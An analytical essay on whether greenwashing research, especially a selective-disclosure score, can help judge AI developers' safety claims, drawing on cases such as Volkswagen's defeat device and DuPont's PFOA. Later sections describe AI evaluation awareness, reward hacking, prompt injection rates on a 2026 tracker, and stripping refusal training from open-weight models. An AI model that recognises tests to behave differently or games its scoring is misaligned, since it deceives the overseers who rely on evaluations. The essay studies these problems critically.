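# The limits of greenwashing research as a guide to AI safety claims

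## How greenwashing research finds what a company left out

Greenwashing is giving a misleadingly good impression of a company's environmental performance. Management scholars took an interest in it as large numbers of companies began to report on themselves. Fewer than half of the world's 250 largest companies issued a sustainability report in 2004, and more than 80 percent did so by 2008, according to figures cited in *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012). By 2016 nearly all of the hundred largest companies in Japan, France and the United Kingdom published one, as Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) note in *Environmental disclosure*, a summary of their research for general readers. More reports may mean more candour or only more publicity, and readers cannot easily tell which from a single report.

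Companies that build artificial intelligence now also publish reports on how dangerous their systems are and what they do about the danger. Some critics have adapted the word "greenwashing" and speak of "safetywashing". How much greenwashing research can help people judge these reports depends on its methods, especially those for detecting what a company chose to leave out.

### Omissions, falsehoods and broken promises

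Selective disclosure means reporting true, favourable information and leaving out the unfavourable, so that the overall picture misleads. *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing* (Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, 2025), a review of 111 studies, mentions British Petroleum's advertisements for its low-carbon energy products, which did not specify what share of the company's portfolio those products made up. Such an advertisement can contain nothing false and still mislead viewers who assume that the rest of the portfolio is similar.

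Another of their examples, Volkswagen's diesel cars, involves a false statement. The company promoted the cars as eco-friendly but programmed them to recognise an emissions test and alter the result. A measurement that the software did not recognise would directly contradict the claim.

A company that announces a policy and does not carry it out breaks a promise, which organisation scholars call decoupling. IKEA launched a "Forest Positive" agenda while critics blamed it for illegal logging in the Carpathian mountains, which would be an example of decoupling if the critics were right. Marquis and Toffel (2012) distinguish decoupling, in which a company creates the appearance of adopting a practice its stakeholders demand, from selective disclosure, in which it may adopt and promise nothing but draws attention to the measurements on which it looks harmless.

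To expose a false statement, a critic needs the true value of the thing stated, and to expose a broken promise, a record of what the company did afterwards. Selective disclosure is harder to expose because the critic has to know about things the company never mentioned, and the report itself contains no clue to them.

Perhaps for that reason, most researchers have studied decoupling, the gap between what companies say and what they do. Lublóy and colleagues count 78 studies of decoupling and only 23 of selective disclosure. Some scholars define greenwashing as selective disclosure about the environment, while others use the word to cover broken promises. Eleven of the 23 selective disclosure studies use the same measure, from *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016).

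### The measure, step by step

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* covers 4,750 companies headquartered in 45 countries, with data from 2004 to 2007. Marquis and colleagues bought the data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental impact and sells the results to investors, governments and academics. An appendix to the paper sets out the calculation.

Trucost first divides a company's revenue among the industries it works in, using a standard set of 464 industries. Government registries, such as the Toxic Release Inventory in the United States, show which pollutants each industry releases and which resources it consumes. Trucost tracks more than 700 indicators, each a measurable impact such as tons of carbon dioxide released or litres of water used, and uses the registry data to identify the ones relevant to the company. R is the number of relevant indicators.

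Next, Trucost goes through the company's annual report, environmental report, website and other public documents and counts the indicators that the company discloses. An indicator counts only if the company gives a figure that covers its operations worldwide. A company that admits to releasing arsenic into rivers without saying how much gets no credit for that indicator. If a company discloses K of the R indicators that it could have disclosed, its *absolute disclosure ratio* is K/R.

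The last step weights each indicator by the damage it represents. For each industry, Trucost estimates how much of each pollutant companies release, and how much of each resource they consume, per dollar of revenue. It multiplies these figures by a company's revenue to estimate the company's own quantities, whether or not the company has reported anything. It then multiplies each quantity by a price for the damage, taken from academic research on the harms that companies cause to others. A ton of greenhouse gas, for example, counts as $31 of damage. The sum over all relevant indicators is the company's total estimated damage, C, and the sum over only the indicators it disclosed is D. The *weighted disclosure ratio*, D/C, is the share of the estimated damage that the company's disclosures cover.

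The score, which the researchers call selective disclosure magnitude, is the difference between the two fractions:

**score = K/R − D/C**

In an earlier draft of the article, Marquis and Toffel illustrate the score with an imaginary railway. Trucost's model links the company's activities to 27 pollutants, and the company publishes worldwide figures for 22 of them. Its absolute disclosure ratio is 22/27, or 0.81, which makes it look very open. But those 22 pollutants account for only 51 percent of the estimated damage, so its weighted ratio is 0.51. The score is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The other 49 percent of the damage comes from the five pollutants it did not report, which might be ammonia, nitrous oxide, methane, a family of refrigerant gases and volatile organic compounds.

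The score also equals the share of the damage that the company left out minus the share of the indicators that it left out. The railway omitted 5 of 27 indicators, or about 19 percent, and those five accounted for 49 percent of the damage, so its score is again 0.30. A positive score therefore means that the omitted indicators are, on average, more damaging than the disclosed ones.

The score can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the appendix to the published article gives examples near both ends. In one, a company has 100 relevant indicators, one of which does 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others. If the company reports the 99 minor indicators and omits the major one, it has disclosed 99% of its indicators but only about 1% of its damage. A smaller example in the appendix has a company with two relevant indicators, greenhouse gases, which cause $300,000 of damage, and arsenic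 in waterways, which causes $700,000.

| What the company reports | Share of indicators (K/R) | Share of damage (D/C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway: 22 of 27 pollutants | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Greenhouse gases, but no arsenic | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Arsenic, but no greenhouse gases | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| The 99 minor indicators of 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Only the one major indicator of 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 |
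| Every relevant indicator | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two companies in the table both score zero because the two fractions are equal in each case. Both fractions are 1 when a company reports everything and 0 when it reports nothing. A partial report also scores zero if the disclosed indicators are, on average, exactly as harmful as the full set. Marquis and Toffel reason that none of these cases involves misrepresentation, since a full report is accurate as a whole and a silent company has offered no picture that could mislead. They recognised that readers might take silence and full disclosure differently, so they reran the analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing. The results were nearly identical, although one marginally significant finding disappeared.

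A negative score means only that a company's omissions don't make it look better, and the company may still withhold a lot. In the draft, the average over 15,037 yearly observations was −0.10, so the typical company leaned slightly toward reporting its more damaging impacts. Heavy industry may explain part of this. A steel or cement maker that reports only its greenhouse gases gets a negative score because that one indicator accounts for most of its damage, though Marquis and Toffel concede that it leaves a lot undisclosed. A mining company that reports most of its releases but omits the ammonia, arsenic and cyanide gets a high score. (A note in the draft calls that score low, but by the formula it is high.)

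The calculation also includes no check on whether the reported figures are true, so a company that understates its emissions gets the same credit as one that measures them honestly. Lublóy and colleagues say the most serious problem is that a company could halve all its emissions, leave its reports unchanged, and keep the same score. This is a fair criticism of a general measure of greenwashing. For isolating omission, though, it is closer to an advantage, because a measure that changed with the pollution itself would confuse dirty companies with secretive ones. The calculation doesn't measure intention either, and Marquis and Toffel accept that a company may omit its worst impacts through inattention.

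Their best-known result, based on this score, is that companies doing more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. Scrutiny here means attention from regulators, campaign groups, journalists or researchers who can expose a company and make that exposure harmful to it.

### What the calculation requires

Anyone who wants to repeat the exercise, in any industry, needs three things.

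Counting omissions requires a *reference list*, the set of items that a company could be expected to report. In the railway example it is the list of 27 pollutants. Without it, a reader couldn't tell whether 22 was all of the pollutants or a tenth of them. Trucost could build its list from data that governments had already collected on which industries release what. But Lublóy and colleagues point out that deciding which indicators are relevant to a particular company takes modelling and expert judgement that outsiders cannot inspect.

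Another is an *outside measurement* of each item, an estimate of a company's impact or risk that does not depend on what the company chooses to report. The railway published nothing about its five worst pollutants, so the figures for those five come from Trucost, which estimates them from industry averages that may not fit a single company well.

The calculation also needs a *weight* for each item, in a common unit, because a ton of ammonia and a ton of carbon dioxide do different amounts of harm, and water is measured in litres. Trucost converts all of these quantities into dollars of damage. Without weights, a company that disclosed 99 of 100 indicators and hid only the catastrophic one would score 99 percent for disclosure.

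Researchers can estimate what a company left out without outside measurements or topic weights. Ten of the studies in the review by Lublóy and colleagues use a method that Huang and others devised for Chinese companies. It starts with 20 topics that companies should cover under Chinese laws, standards and guidelines, such as water consumption, greenhouse gas emissions and environmental policy. The researchers read each company's reports and calculate the percentage of topics missing and the percentage of covered topics described only in general terms, with no verifiable facts or figures. The greenwashing score is the geometric mean of the two percentages (the square root of their product). The reviewers object that the method counts every topic the same for every company, whatever its industry.

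Xia and others, by contrast, matched company reports with the government's record of environmental penalties, and counted a company as greenwashing if it had received a penalty and did not disclose it. Their reference list of what a company should disclose has only one item, so no weighting is needed, and the outside evidence is very strong because the regulator itself imposed the penalty. The reviewers think the method is powerful but of limited use where disclosure rules are strict and the press is free, since nearly all penalties become public there anyway.

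### What AI developers publish

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. These models learn from very large amounts of text and other data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, as ordinary software does. A single model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about biology. Its developers do not know in advance everything it will be able to do, so they have to test it to find out.

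Such a test is called an evaluation. It examines what an AI model can do or how it behaves, to inform a judgment about risk. An evaluation might test whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw, or whether it gives a novice real help toward making a biological weapon. Poor performance by the model often helps the developer's reputation, because a model that fails at dangerous tasks appears safer. Some models also show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are being tested. This may change how they behave, which would make the result a weak guide to their behaviour in ordinary use.

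An AI developer reports its evaluations and safety measures in a system card (sometimes called a model card), which it publishes with a model. Many developers also have a safety framework, a standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. A system card is roughly like a polluter's sustainability report, and a safety framework is closer to a pledge. Either can contain safety claims, which are a developer's public statements about how dangerous its AI system is or how well it manages the danger.

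A developer can also use a model inside the company, often before or without releasing it publicly. This is called internal deployment. Because a system card normally accompanies a release, a model used only internally may have no card.

Each of the environmental faults has a counterpart in AI safety claims. A developer could publish a wrong test result. It could promise in its safety framework to hold a model back until certain protections were ready, then release the model without them. Or it could run forty evaluations and publish only the thirty that came out well, with every figure accurate. The 2016 score would be useful only in the last case. To compute it, an outsider would need to know that there were forty evaluations and have some idea of what the other ten showed and how much of the danger they concerned.

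### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The borrowing from greenwashing began with the word "safetywashing", which Scholl (2022) proposed in a short post of that title on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, among other things. He thought a name would make the practice easier to notice. Scholl wrote that the oil company Chevron had spent little on a butterfly reserve in southern California and many millions on television advertisements about it, though he warned in a footnote that the claim came from a book hostile to the company. He expected something similar in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. As the field attracted more money and attention, people would have more reason to present their projects as helpful to alignment when they were not. His example was a company that set out to train models to operate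 every piece of software with a programming interface, and described this as the safest path to general intelligence. A reader replied that he had often heard the word in 2018 among people working on AI ethics.

Lizka Vaintrob posted *Beware safety-washing* on a neighbouring forum a few months later, having written most of it before noticing Scholl's post. It lists ways an AI company might safety-wash, such as choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or starting a safety team, featuring it in the press and giving it little power. The list is more about emphasis and commitments that lack substance than about missing data. As remedies, Vaintrob suggested standards and outside validation, similar to certificates for the humane treatment of farm animals, but admitted that companies might learn to game them.

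*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word differently from Scholl two years earlier, to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, and measures how closely safety benchmarks track capability. Benchmarks are standard tests with comparable scores. The researchers gave each chat model a single capability score, using a statistical method that finds the one dimension along which the models differ most across benchmarks of general ability. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking on capability. Two popular tests of whether a model gives people the answers they prefer had correlations with capability of 78.7 and 62.1 percent, where the researchers treat anything under 40 percent as low. A developer could raise such a score by training a larger model and advertise the increase as progress on safety.

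Ren and colleagues carefully test the benchmarks themselves, which has little to do with whether a developer left any out. Their results do bear on what a reference list for AI should contain, because if the list were full of benchmarks whose scores rise with general ability, a company would get credit for reporting the same thing many times. They add that a low correlation with general ability does not make a benchmark good.

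"AI washing" is a separate term that concerns claims about using AI at all. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of consumers' moral judgments, applies it to companies that either overstate or play down their use of AI. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) examines the gap between what companies say about AI and what they do, as research on decoupling does. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) makes the most systematic comparison with greenwashing, matching each type of AI washing to a greenwashing counterpart. The types include all the faults described above. A company that sells a rule-based program as AI makes a false statement, and a company that publishes an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it makes an empty promise. Under "omitted limitations", Elsayed pairs a company that does not disclose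 that people check its system's output by hand with a manufacturer that does not disclose its suppliers' emissions. Both are examples of selective disclosure, but Elsayed's scheme only classifies cases and gives no way to score them.

Two other 2026 papers deal more directly with developers' safety reports. The abstract of *Safety Washing* presents the term as new, four years after Scholl's post, and uses it for the systematic overestimation of safety by current evaluation methods. It proposes its own index, a rubric for auditors with several criteria. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* covers models that anyone can download and modify, and states that developers have reason to show their systems in a good light and may disclose selectively. It suggests remedies including third-party audits and checks by the platforms that distribute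 the models, but not a count of omissions.

So the word has travelled a long way and the 2016 measure hardly at all. Nobody seems to have run the calculation on an AI developer. Three differences between pollution and AI risk could account for that, one for each thing that the calculation requires, and each is a claim that a few awkward cases might overturn:

- Outsiders can measure pollution for themselves, while much of the information about an AI model's risks sits inside the company that built it.
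- Many AI safety claims concern harm that has not happened, so nobody has a record of damage from which to derive the weights.
- No agreed list of evaluations exists against which an outsider could count the missing ones.

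## How independent the measurement of pollution is

Outsiders can, in principle, measure pollution without the company's permission. Once smoke leaves a chimney or waste water runs into a river, people beyond the company's fence can take a sample. The mass or concentration of a substance in that sample is a physical quantity, so two laboratories that test it should get roughly the same figure. Instruments on aircraft and satellites can also detect leaks of some gases, because those gases absorb light at particular wavelengths.

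### Methane from the air

Oil and gas sites leak methane, the main component of natural gas. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates the national total largely by multiplying counts of equipment and activity by average leak rates. Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions*, note that recent syntheses of field measurements are about 1.5 to 2 times higher than the official estimates. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) chartered a jet with methane sensors and made more than 30 flights between June and October 2023, over areas that account for more than 70 percent of onshore US oil and gas production. It reported emissions more than four times as high as EPA's estimates. EDF campaigns on methane, so a reader might discount its figure somewhat, but the other measurements also exceed EPA's estimates.

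These studies cover whole regions, and greenwashing research needs figures for single companies. Lepere, Maso and colleagues (2025), in *Emissions dissonance*, tried to produce some. They took observed emissions from Climate Trace, a non-profit project that combines data from over 300 satellites with thousands of sensors on land, at sea and in the air. They took reported emissions for the same year, 2022, from a commercial database of company filings. Both sets of figures covered only direct emissions, meaning those from a company's own sites. For each company the researchers calculated the gap as a share of what it had reported:

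**gap = (observed − reported) / reported**

The researchers treated a gap of up to 20 percent in either direction between reported and observed emissions as ordinary uncertainty. Of the 279 companies they could compare, 75 under-reported by more than that. The median gap among the 75 was 248 percent, so observed emissions were about three and a half times the reported ones. Thirty-three of the 75 were US energy companies, and 35 said an auditor had checked their sustainability reporting.

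The outside figure is less independent than the word "observed" implies, because for oil and gas Climate Trace combines its data with engineering models that estimate leaks, flaring and fuel use at each site. It publishes no numerical margin of error for these results, and some of the gap could come from errors in the models.

The comparison also depended on records of who operates each site and in what proportion, because a plume over an oilfield can't be traced to a company without them. ARC Resources, a Canadian producer, holds 43.37 percent of one group of sites in Alberta and 16.85 percent of another in British Columbia, and Lepere and colleagues divided the emissions accordingly. Climate Trace has such information for only 14 of about 80 subsectors. The researchers also kept only exact matches between company names in the two databases. Fewer than 5 percent of the 5,970 companies that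 had reported their emissions remained in the comparison.

It is fairly safe to conclude that official figures for US methane are too low. How much any one company's figures understate its emissions is far less certain, even though satellites can detect methane.

### Trucost's estimates

The 2016 greenwashing study relied on Trucost, which estimated each company's pollution from its revenue and industry averages. Suppose two cement makers each have $1 billion in annual revenue, but only one has fitted modern filters. Under the method Marquis and Toffel describe in their draft, Trucost would assign both the same dust emissions. A company that charged high prices would also appear to pollute more than a cheaper rival that made the same amount of cement. Trucost shows companies how it has divided their revenue among industries, and some send back more detail, which improves the division but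 doesn't change the averages.

The averages come partly from economic models of trade between industries and partly from national pollution registries, including those of the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Companies supply much of the data in these registries, so Trucost judges what a company leaves out of its public reports partly by what other companies in its industry have told their governments. Walker (2018) calls the accuracy of the Canadian registry understudied and argues that industry's self-reported figures need verification.

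Estimating damage from revenue may not matter very much for the score itself, which depends on which pollutants make up most of a company's damage. An industry average can show well enough that arsenic matters in mining and hardly at all in banking. The estimate matters more for the study's best-known finding, that companies doing more environmental damage disclose less selectively. That finding uses the same estimate, so "more damaging" mostly means earning more money in dirtier industries. The finding can't show that a company with dirty plants reports differently from a cleaner competitor of the same size. Marquis and Toffel adjust for sales and broad industry group, which removes some of the effect of size but does not add plant-level pollution data.

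Meketa's *GHG Consistency Among Data Providers* (2024), a comparison by an investment consultancy, found similar problems in the greenhouse gas estimates that investors buy. For large US companies, providers' figures for direct emissions and bought energy matched almost perfectly. For emissions from supply chains and product use, across a worldwide index, the correlations between providers ranged from 42 to 89 percent, and their lists of the 15 largest emitters had only three names in common. Every provider's estimates of these emissions tracked revenue more closely than companies' own reported figures did.

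Whether companies disclose their emissions or vendors estimate them can change a research result. Researchers writing for PRI, a network of responsible investors, found no relationship between companies' emissions and their stock returns or financial performance once they measured emissions per dollar of revenue and separated vendors' estimates from companies' disclosed figures.

### A registry that companies fill in

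The most important of Trucost's sources is probably the Toxics Release Inventory, the US registry. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. (The same Act requires local officials to plan for chemical accidents, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) explains.)

The U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011) requires manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees to file a report if they use more than 10,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or make or process more than 25,000 pounds. EPA can add industries and change the thresholds. For each listed chemical, the plant must report how much went into each part of the environment, such as air or water, and how its waste was treated. A senior manager signs to certify that the form is accurate and complete, and EPA puts the figures in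 a public database, which now covers more than 21,000 facilities.

Congress also let plants report their pollution without taking new measurements. A plant may use monitoring data if it already has some, and otherwise "reasonable estimates", so some figures in the database may never have been measured.

The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* lists the kinds of estimate that Congress had in mind, such as engineering calculations and subtraction. To estimate by subtraction, a plant takes the quantity of a chemical it bought, subtracts the quantity that ended up in its products, and counts the remainder as released. Small errors in these quantities can cause large errors in the estimate. For example, if a plant buys 1,000,000 pounds and ships 990,000 in its products, it has released 10,000. If its figure for the products is off by up to 1 percent, the estimate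 could be anywhere from 100 to 19,900 pounds.

The EPA allows four methods. According to the Sierra Club (2023), a campaign group, the method that plants use most often is also the most dependent on assumptions and subjective judgement.

### What checks on the registry found

EPA reported that toxic releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, according to a 2002 Brookings account. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA's monitors recorded. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always record matching reductions.

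They also checked the data against Benford's law. In many large collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits more evenly. If the monitors' readings follow the law, honest reports of the same pollution should too. The check costs little, but it misses some errors. For example, if every plant reported exactly half its true emissions, the first digits would still follow the law. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied the law to lead and found that the reports had become more accurate, a result they present as a puzzle.

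Campaign groups have mostly alleged under-reporting. In *Who's Counting?*, the Environmental Integrity Project uses studies by the Texas state regulator to argue that the inventory dramatically underestimates air pollution from petrochemical plants. Companies can also over-report by mistake. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, noticed that a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in one year, 1,954 the next and 5,556 the year after that. EPA's records implied that more than 1,100 pounds of the last figure were hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. Oregon's regulators, who make companies show their calculations, had a figure of 0.53 pounds for the year before. Boeing had counted the chromium in the materials it bought without subtracting what stayed on the aircraft or in its filters.

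EPA staff had called Boeing about its figures, but the factory told them the data were accurate, and the wrong numbers stayed in the database. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, staff call the plants that report the largest changes from the previous year, among others. This is a good way to spot suspicious figures, but EPA had no figures of its own to compare with Boeing's.

ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29 percent found errors in their reports. That share probably does not hold for the whole registry. Plants that overstate their emissions are more likely to appear among the riskiest, and they have more reason to correct their reports than plants that understate them.

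The data still contain real information. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, linked the inventory to birth and death records and found that prenatal exposure to reported releases was associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weight. This pattern would be hard to explain if the reports were entirely invented. The reports are probably good enough to show which industries release what, which is mainly what Trucost needs, but often not good enough to judge a particular plant.

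### How much harm a pound does

Even if the quantities released were measured perfectly, someone would still have to decide how to weight them. For years the headline number from the inventory was total pounds released, which counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen and ignores whether anyone lives nearby. Brookings warned that this rewarded large cuts in fairly safe chemicals over small cuts in very dangerous ones, and that companies could replace a listed chemical with a more toxic unlisted one. It added that any measure of toxic risk would be politically controversial and scientifically debatable.

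Trucost's dollar values are an attempt at such a measure, but they can't be more precise than the data behind them. The inventory's form groups hexavalent chromium with trivalent chromium, which is not a known carcinogen, so EPA has to assume how much of the total is the dangerous kind. Weights also change with the science. After EPA concluded that the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, an industrial gas, was 30 times higher than it had thought, the same tonnage counted for 30 times as much. Several plants then revised their reported emissions of the gas.

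A disagreement over how to weight pollutants can reverse a verdict on selective disclosure. Suppose a company releases 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 tonnes of methane, and reports only the carbon dioxide. Lepere and colleagues cite one figure that makes a tonne of methane 25 times as harmful as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and another that gives it 80 times the warming power over 20 years. The company has reported two thirds of its weighted emissions if methane counts 25 times as much as carbon dioxide, but only 38% if it counts 80 times as much.

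| Weight given to methane | Methane, in tonnes of carbon dioxide | Share of indicators disclosed | Share of damage disclosed | Selective disclosure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times | 50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 80 times | 160 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

With the lower weight, the company has reported its more damaging gas and looks candid, but with the higher weight it has hidden the more damaging one. Its emissions and its report are the same in both rows, and both weights are respectable. The choice between them depends on how much one cares about warming in the next 20 years compared with the rest of the century, and measurement can't settle that.

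### Cars that recognised the test

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests that regulators ran to a published procedure. The cars sat on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed schedule of speeds, which Volkswagen's software could recognise. In ordinary driving, the software turned the pollution controls down. AI researchers have a similar worry about evaluation awareness, though a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

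The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, paid a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in 2013. The team drove them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both met the limits in a laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The council had hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean.

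This outside measurement worked well because several things were already in place. Anyone could rent the car. The law set a limit in grams per mile that the team could compare its readings with. The university had experience with portable equipment because of a 1998 settlement, in which makers of heavy diesel engines accused by EPA of a similar deception agreed to have their engines tested on the road.

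The measurements also left the cause unknown. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested them again and found that they still emitted too much. The company admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the tests, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year. Outsiders found the pollution with a modest research grant, but getting the explanation took a government that could keep the cars off the market.

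### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981, 3M, which manufactured PFOA, told DuPont that the chemical had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont looked at seven births among women who worked with PFOA and found eye or facial defects in two of the babies. By 1984, DuPont knew that PFOA had reached the local tap water. In 1991, its scientists set an internal safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water, and the company found about three times that level in one local supply. The company did not tell the public or regulators.

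DuPont had measured PFOA, but outsiders had no reason to look for it. The chemical was not on the Toxics Release Inventory's list, and under the U.S. Code the EPA may add a chemical only when there is sufficient evidence that it causes harm. Much of that evidence was in DuPont's own files. A critic with Trucost's data would have found nothing missing from DuPont's reports, because a substance that nobody outside the company considers dangerous is not on the reference list and is given no weight.

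The information came out because a farmer whose cattle were dying sued DuPont in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the company's internal documents by court order and wrote to EPA about them in 2001. EPA accused DuPont of breaking a law that requires companies to report evidence of substantial risk, and the company settled for $16.5 million in 2005. A separate settlement with local residents paid for a panel of three epidemiologists, who used health data from about 69,000 people. By 2012 they had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

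The panel worked about 30 years after the rat study. Outsiders could establish the danger for themselves, but only after tens of thousands of people had drunk the water.

### Physical traces, laws and instruments

Even without legislation, pollution differs from AI risk because the pollutant leaves the site. Researchers could measure a Volkswagen's emissions on the road without the company's consent, and epidemiologists could find PFOA in residents' blood long after DuPont had decided to say nothing. Such traces let outsiders correct a company's account even when the company resists, although the DuPont case suggests that the correction may come very late.

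Most of what greenwashing researchers used came from outside their field. Congress chose the listed chemicals and required plants to report on them, and without registries of that kind Trucost would have had little data for its averages. Other laws set the limits against which a reading from a Volkswagen's exhaust could be judged. Monitoring also depends on rules. When Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, monitoring was in some cases too costly and complicated to be practical. It is far more feasible now, but a former senior member of EPA's enforcement staff told ProPublica that it remains rare because few rules require it.

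Governments are still building this system. In March 2025 California's air regulator announced a $100 million project to buy satellite data on greenhouse gases. Lepere and colleagues propose going further by making the satellite-based figure for an oil or gas site's methane emissions the official one, which a company could change only by approved methods. Outsiders now have to show that a company's number is wrong, and the proposal would shift the burden of proof to the company.

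The contrast between pollution and AI therefore exists partly because pollution reporting has had longer to develop. Before 1986, the United States had no national registry of what chemical plants released, and a registry could be created for an industry that lacks one today. Released AI models also resemble the Volkswagens, since anyone who can use one can run tests that its developer did not choose. The physical difference matters most for unreleased models and unpublished risk studies, which are more like DuPont's files because they may leave nothing outside the company to sample.

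## AI risk information that only the developer holds

AI developers differ in how much information and access they give outsiders for checking safety claims. Some publish models for anyone to download, while others keep their models on their own computers and let people use them over the internet. Every frontier developer also keeps some information inside the company, such as records of what its unreleased models did in tests.

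Outsiders can test a released model much as the West Virginia team tested Volkswagen's cars, and they can do more with a model they can download. To learn about anything the developer keeps internal, they depend on the developer, its staff, or someone the model has harmed.

| What outsiders can reach | What they can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the model (open-weight models) | How this version behaves, with or without its safeguards, in tests that others can repeat | What the developer's own tests found, and what people do with their copies |
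| A public interface to the model | How the model and its safeguards together respond to chosen inputs, and how rival models compare | How the model behaves without safeguards, and how often it fails in ordinary use |
| Neither (unreleased models, internal use, logs, security) | Whatever the developer, its staff or an injured party reveals | Nearly everything else, including how many such models exist |

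### Models that anyone can download

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. When a developer publishes these weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without asking permission, remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and see what it does. Laboratories that download the same model have identical copies, so they can repeat each other's tests more easily than if they were sampling pollution in a river, where the water changes from day to day.

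Investigators sometimes need a model without restrictions on dangerous material. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to analyse the logs of an attack on its own systems in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it first tried two of Anthropic's models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had no such restrictions. Hugging Face was using the models as tools, not testing them, but researchers who study how a model handles dangerous material can run into the same refusals.

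Even someone with a full copy of the model's weights lacks much of what the developer knows, including what it found when it tested the model before release. If the developer discovered that the model could help with some unusual kind of attack and kept quiet, outsiders could in principle find this too, but only if they thought to look for it, and nobody outside DuPont thought to look for PFOA. No one, including the developer, has full records of how people use the model, because each copy runs on its owner's machine.

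OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their flagship models, which feature in most arguments about safety claims, so outsiders have to study them through the public interface.

### Testing a released model from outside

People who use a hosted model send text to the developer's computers and get text back. An independent tester can do the same thousands of times, with inputs that the developer didn't choose.

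Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public collection of such results, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December 2026. According to Gray Swan (2026), it covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Another measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page or document it will read. Others concern chemical and biological misuse, data protection and bias.

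The models differ widely. The figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which both summarise a report by the news site TechCrunch.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking | Prompt injection (within 15 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | |
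| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | | 94.3% |

The blank cells are figures that the two articles omit. Gray Swan's announcement reports reward hacking rates of 0.7 to 9.5 percent for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The low end doesn't quite match the lowest rate of 0.8 percent, perhaps because the two sources cover different versions.

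The last column needs some care. It gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, which is much higher than the chance that any single attack does. If each attack succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the figure in the column would be:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵**

For the Nvidia model, a 94.3 percent success rate over 15 attacks corresponds to about 17 percent per attack. For Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3 percent corresponds to about 0.16 percent. These conversions are rough because real attackers learn from their failures, so the attacks are probably not independent. The choice of figure still matters a lot, because Nvidia could describe its model as resisting five attacks out of six even though an attacker who made 15 attempts would nearly always get through.

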